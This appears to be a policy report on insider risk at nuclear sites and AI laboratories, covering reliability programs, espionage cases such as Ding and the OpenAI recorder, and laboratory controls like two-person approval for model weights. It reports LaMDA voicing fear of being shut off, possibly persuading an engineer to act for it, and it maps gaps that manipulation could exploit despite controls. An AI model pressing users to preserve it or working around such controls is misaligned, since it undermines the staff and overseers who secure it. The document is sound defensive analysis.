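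Reliability programs look for impairment whatever its cause, so they are well suited to detecting destabilization. A supervisor at an Energy Department site who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must immediately remove that person from sensitive duties. Signs of unreliability include unusual stress, marked changes in behavior and uncontrolled anger. The supervisor doesn't have to know whether an AI companion, a divorce or an illness caused the problem. Anyone who takes five or more consecutive days of sick leave must also see a program doctor or psychologist in person before returning to normal duties.

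Members of both programs must report their own problems as well as their colleagues'. In the Air Force, they must report mental health treatment by telehealth if it could affect their reliability. Someone who discusses the same distress with a chatbot has not received treatment, so he might think he has nothing to report, but he must still report anything that could impair his work.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made the rules for the department's program expire after five years unless the department renewed them. The department withdrew the measure in July after objections, but a parallel proposal remained open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

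### Why people hide problems

Reliability programs can miss problems they do not test for. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that airmen who guarded nuclear missiles in Wyoming had belonged to a drug ring that went undetected for months. The airmen used LSD, which the Pentagon had dropped from its routine drug tests in 2006, and their colleagues' duty to report did not expose the ring at once. A program that includes no questions about AI use could similarly overlook its effects.

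Doctors had declared the Germanwings co-pilot unfit for work, but he did not tell his airline. French investigators thought he probably kept silent partly because he feared losing his right to fly and the income that came with it.

Less extreme concealment appears to be common among pilots. In *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots. About 56% said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate, and about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. Pilots with a grievance about the system may have been more likely to answer, and nuclear workers may behave differently. But nuclear workers face a similar choice, because they can also lose work they value by answering truthfully.

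The nuclear programs make honesty somewhat safer. The Department of the Air Force states that losing certification is "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action", and members can regain it once the problem has passed. The Energy Department protects employees' pay during temporary removal. But it also resolves any doubt against the employee, and a judge reviewing a permanent removal will not consider evidence that the employee has recovered since the decision. An employee who reads those rules might reasonably decide to say as little as possible.

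The military program already has a way to take someone off duty without revealing why. A sexual assault victim who chooses confidential reporting must tell a medical officer about anything that could affect her work. If necessary, the medical officer tells the certifying official to suspend her, without disclosing the assault. A similar arrangement could let an employee tell a doctor about an AI companion, or a threat to publish his conversations with it, without his commander learning the details. Confidentiality could not cover disclosures of classified information, which security staff need to know about.

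Clinicians could also start asking about AI. The Energy Department's psychologists would not need a new rule to do this, because they can vary their questions depending on the answers. A psychologist might ask everyone whether they use a chatbot for company or advice, then ask about sleep, contact with friends and any new suspicion of colleagues. These questions could help reveal AI-associated delusions early, and asking everyone would avoid singling anyone out. If psychologists demanded to read the conversations, people would probably learn to deny using chatbots. Nobody has tested whether such questions work in a reliability program, where people could lose their jobs over their answers.

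### Managers and "positive deterrence"

Most officials and AI laboratory staff are not in a reliability program, so their managers are more likely than a psychologist to see that something is wrong. According to the critical path model, managers can also make the danger worse by ignoring a problem or overreacting to it. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) lists inadequate investigation as another harmful response. In case files from Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat center, troubling behavior tended to appear before suspicious computer activity, so a manager may have a chance to help before monitoring software has anything to detect.

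Theis recommends positive deterrence, which means giving employees reasons to act in the organization's interest. The methods include fair treatment, recognition, support from supervisors and a reasonable balance between work and home. Monitoring and punishment remain necessary, but Theis argues that they can worsen the threat if an organization relies on them alone.

Supportive management competes directly with what a sycophantic companion offers. An employee who gets recognition and a fair hearing at work has less need for software that tells him he deserves better. But the evidence is indirect. Research has linked supportive management to other benefits for organizations, while Theis calls its effect on insider threats "hypothesized". Companies with good managers may also hire more carefully or pay more, which could itself explain fewer insider incidents. One reason to try it anyway is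 that the risk is low, since treating people fairly is worthwhile even if it prevents no espionage.

### "No Dark Corners"

Coworkers see more of each other than any manager or security office does. In *Tackling the Insider Threat*, Catrantzos (2010) proposed an approach called "No Dark Corners" that uses this. He compared each employee to a co-pilot, who shares responsibility for the flight and can take over if the pilot falters.

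The approach has three main parts. Experienced colleagues work closely with new employees throughout probation and never leave them alone with critical equipment. Employers arrange sensitive work so that a knowledgeable colleague can see it, in person or by camera. Teams regularly review their own work and discuss how to improve it, instead of leaving all checking to auditors.

Catrantzos thought heavy monitoring by specialists could backfire. Managers he consulted said employees who resent being watched find ways around the system and teach them to newcomers, which also helps anyone who intends harm. Employees more readily accept a camera that helps a team member get assistance after an accident than one that managers use to catch mistakes.

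The proposal came from a literature review and a Delphi study, in which experts give opinions over several rounds and reconsider them after seeing each other's answers. These methods can produce good ideas but do not show that the ideas work. Catrantzos himself called for trials comparing similar organizations or following one over time. He also cited a hotel chain whose losses from armed robbery fell by 84% after it put cameras in open view, but robbers are outsiders who can choose another target.

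He also focused mainly on infiltrators who join an organization to attack it, and considered them more dangerous than disgruntled long-serving employees. An AI companion, by contrast, is more likely to influence someone who already has the team's trust. Close colleagues might notice if it was destabilizing that person, but they may see no signs at work that the person is unwittingly disclosing information.

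Catrantzos also wanted employers to dismiss new staff at the first misgivings and keep only outstanding performers, which could make matters worse. A new operator would then have good reason to hide a sleepless week or an alarming message from a stranger, and might tell an AI companion about it instead. Employers could keep the plan's close teamwork while promising that asking for help will not count against anyone on probation.

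### Counseling and company on the night shift

Many employers offer counseling through employee assistance programs. In The MIROR Journal (2023), a West Point publication on insider risk, Lewis Call of the Defense Department's insider threat program urged staff to use these services for stress, debt, family trouble and drinking. He also urged them to speak up about a colleague whose behavior had changed, which people often avoid because it feels like telling on a friend. At the time, the department planned to put prevention and assistance coordinators at every installation and to open an anonymous hotline. Call gave no figures on whether these services prevent insider incidents.

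Counseling addresses many of the crises that preceded espionage in Herbig's data, so it is a sensible precaution even without such figures. It is only partly confidential for members of a reliability program, because they must report treatment that could affect their work. Counselors should explain this limit at the start.

Isolated shift workers also need people to talk to. An AI companion will answer at three in the morning, when the counseling office is probably closed and friends are asleep. An employer could arrange a counselor who takes calls at night, overlap shifts so that crews have time to talk, and avoid leaving the same person alone for weeks. Nobody has tested whether these measures reduce reliance on companions, but they would give a tired operator a chance to mention a strange suspicion about a colleague to someone who knows that colleague and the plant.

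## Insider protection at AI laboratories

Some AI laboratory employees could do as much harm as a weapons operator, but no reliability program covers them. A laboratory would have trouble creating one because it is usually part of a private company that hires worldwide, and because many of its researchers expect to argue openly about whether their work is safe.

### What laboratory staff can reach

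Most laboratory staff hold no security clearance, so the government's rules on vetting and foreign contacts don't apply to them. Many are also foreign nationals. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including an employee, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled its newest models for everyone. The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Such an order is much cruder than vetting because it treats a trusted researcher the same as a new hire with a false résumé.

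Few employees need access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Other employees can change the training data or the code that rewards good answers, which can alter how the model behaves after release. Many more employees know about research results, plans and security weaknesses.

Laboratory staff also talk to capable models all day to write code, plan experiments and judge results. Their employer controls these assistants, so a foreign service can't own them as it might own a companion app. But a model could influence its users even without a hostile controller. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) treats a trusted AI system as a possible insider, and argues that AI research and traditional personnel security have had no meaningful contact.

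### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has not been tried, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

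Some of the alleged evidence comes from AI and other software. *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that from mid-August, Alfozan allegedly asked a workplace tool where executives and outside partners held their meetings. In late September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build and hide a recorder. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026) reports that prosecutors later found dozens of recordings and some AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content.

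It is unclear whom the recordings were for, if anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) describes a court filing that alleges frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to return home to work on an AI project. When the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan allegedly replied "100". This looks like it could be either the early stages of cultivation or an ordinary attempt to hire a skilled engineer.

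The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the former OpenAI engineer was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). In November, Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported. Jury selection is scheduled to begin on January 20.

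If the allegations are true, stricter limits on access to model weights would not have stopped him, because he was collecting conversations. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The recordings allegedly date from throughout September, so someone was probably recording meetings for weeks before staff found the device. The questions about meeting rooms started earlier, but a new employee looking for a room might ask something similar, so an alert for every such question would mostly flag innocent people.

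### Borrowed and invented identities

Spies can also pretend to work at a laboratory. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* that the security company Proofpoint found China-linked hackers posing as former US officials and an Anthropic employee. The hackers approached American AI policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. They needed only enough trust to get someone to hand over access, which takes much less time than cultivation. The targets could have checked by contacting the real person through a known address, but an invented persona has no real person to contact.

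Constantin reported that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they joined. Identity checks at hiring can help catch impostors, but they don't protect employees from later pressure.

### Linwei Ding

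Linwei Ding, a Google engineer and Chinese citizen, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. According to the Justice Department's indictment, a Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer within weeks of the first uploads, and he later founded his own company in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

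Ding avoided detection by pasting the material into a notes program on his work laptop before uploading it. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. Google did not question him until December 2023, after it noticed further uploads. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any company information from his personal accounts, but did not mention the earlier files.

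An AI companion would probably have added little to this case. Ding had started copying files before the first known job offer, and he wanted money and status that a simulated friend could not provide. The case is more useful as a warning about relying on Google's badge logs, which showed that someone had scanned Ding's badge but not who. A manager who expected to see him in person might have noticed he was missing.

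### Blake Lemoine

Blake Lemoine's case is the nearest precedent for a model changing an employee's conduct with no adversary involved. Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group. In 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, to test whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language, and he came to believe it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Google reviewed and rejected the claim.

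Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to congressional staff about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. Before he lost access to his work account, he emailed about 200 colleagues and asked them to take good care of LaMDA in his absence. He also told his story to the Washington Post and published an edited transcript of his conversations with the system. Google dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

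People disagree about how much LaMDA changed Lemoine. Some think its fluent replies, including a description of its fear of being turned off, persuaded him to act on its behalf. But he asked some leading questions, including one that assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. He was also a priest and said his conclusion rested on his religious beliefs, so he may have been unusually open to the idea. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. This suggests that Lemoine's own outlook mattered, although any colleagues who privately agreed with him had little reason to say so.

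Lemoine saw himself as following his conscience, while Google saw a breach of confidentiality, and both could be right. Anthropic has since hired a researcher to study whether models might have interests that matter morally, so a laboratory can't reasonably treat asking that question as a warning sign. How a person acts on the belief matters more than the belief itself. For example, an engineer who thought a model was suffering might try to copy its weights to protect it. A rule requiring a second person's approval could stop him without anyone having to judge his beliefs.

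### Controls that carry over

Laboratories have already adopted some controls of this kind. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that more than one person must approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described requiring two people to authorize access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems holding them. These controls suit laboratories because they apply to everyone, whatever their nationality or private life.

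Limiting how fast data can leave the company's network helps protect model weights because the files are so large. If the weights fill one terabyte and the company allows only one megabyte per second to leave, copying them out would take almost 12 days, which gives monitoring software a long time to detect the transfer. But a valuable training technique might fit in three sentences, and an engineer could describe it to an AI companion in less than a minute.

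The last column of the table is an inference about what manipulation could still achieve with these controls in place.

| What needs protection | Useful controls | What manipulation could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Access for very few people, two approvals, limits on outgoing data | Learning who has access and how the safeguards work |
| Training code and data | A second person's review, and a log of every change | A subtle change that a hurried reviewer approves |
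| Research results and plans | Separate projects, with access only for those who need it | Disclosure of anything the user remembers |
| Decisions about training and release | Several decision-makers, who record their reasons | Misplaced certainty in someone the others trust |

Logs are most useful for the first two rows because they show who opened or changed a file. A second reviewer helps less if both people ask the same model whether a change is safe.

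Laboratories have also strengthened physical security and watched staff more closely. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI has installed fingerprint controls and keeps some systems disconnected from outside networks. In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The company said it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. At Meta, even senior vice presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

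These measures suggest that security has improved since The Washington Times (2024) reported that researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had found very weak defenses at some leading laboratories. But most of the newer information comes from the companies or people familiar with their plans, and it does not show how well the measures work. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of quietly dropping a commitment to strong insider protection at one of its security levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy did exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to stop.

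### Measures that are hard to adopt

US law limits how far a private employer can copy a reliability program. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving staff polygraph tests, with some exceptions. Disability law generally allows employers to ask medical and psychological questions only when they have a good job-related reason. A laboratory would therefore have trouble justifying a yearly psychological interview for every researcher, but it might have a better case for interviewing the few people who can copy model weights or change a major training run.

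California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, forbids employers from demanding access to employees' personal online accounts, except when an employer reasonably believes the content is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The law covers messages and online services, which probably include conversations with an AI companion.

Employers also generally can't exclude people because of their national origin. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to evaluate whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. But a laboratory that distrusted all its foreign staff would lose people it needs and give those who stayed a reason to resent it. It would also miss American insiders, who made up all of Herbig's database.

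Laboratories can legally restrict staff to the information their own projects need, but this is unpopular. Researchers often solve problems by asking someone on another project, and many choose a laboratory because they can see what others are doing. Hiding most results from other teams would slow their work and leave fewer people able to notice a dangerous mistake. A laboratory could start by restricting access to model weights and security details, which most researchers don't need, and leave safety results open to as many staff as possible.

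### Insider controls and dissent

On October 9, 2026, the day the FBI arrested Alfozan, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two cases have no known connection. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

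The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. An employee can have a good reason to talk to an outside evaluator and still share something without permission. But if colleagues can't tell what the three did wrong, they may avoid conversations that the company would have allowed.

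OpenAI had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024. He said he had warned the board that the company was poorly protected against foreign espionage, and that OpenAI told him the warning was one reason for his dismissal. The company denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. He said OpenAI also accused him of leaking because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. Rules against leaks can therefore affect the people who most want better security.

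Discouraging dissent may also help recruiters. An employee who has the doubts about AI work that Mulligan described might confide in a companion if he thinks nobody at the company will listen, or trust a stranger who claims to be a journalist or an independent evaluator. The hackers who posed as an Anthropic employee could also use a false identity to deceive a worried researcher.

A laboratory could make this harder by telling staff which outside evaluators they may contact, how to verify them and what they may share without asking. If it suspects a breach, someone outside the researcher's management should investigate, since the researcher may have criticized those managers.
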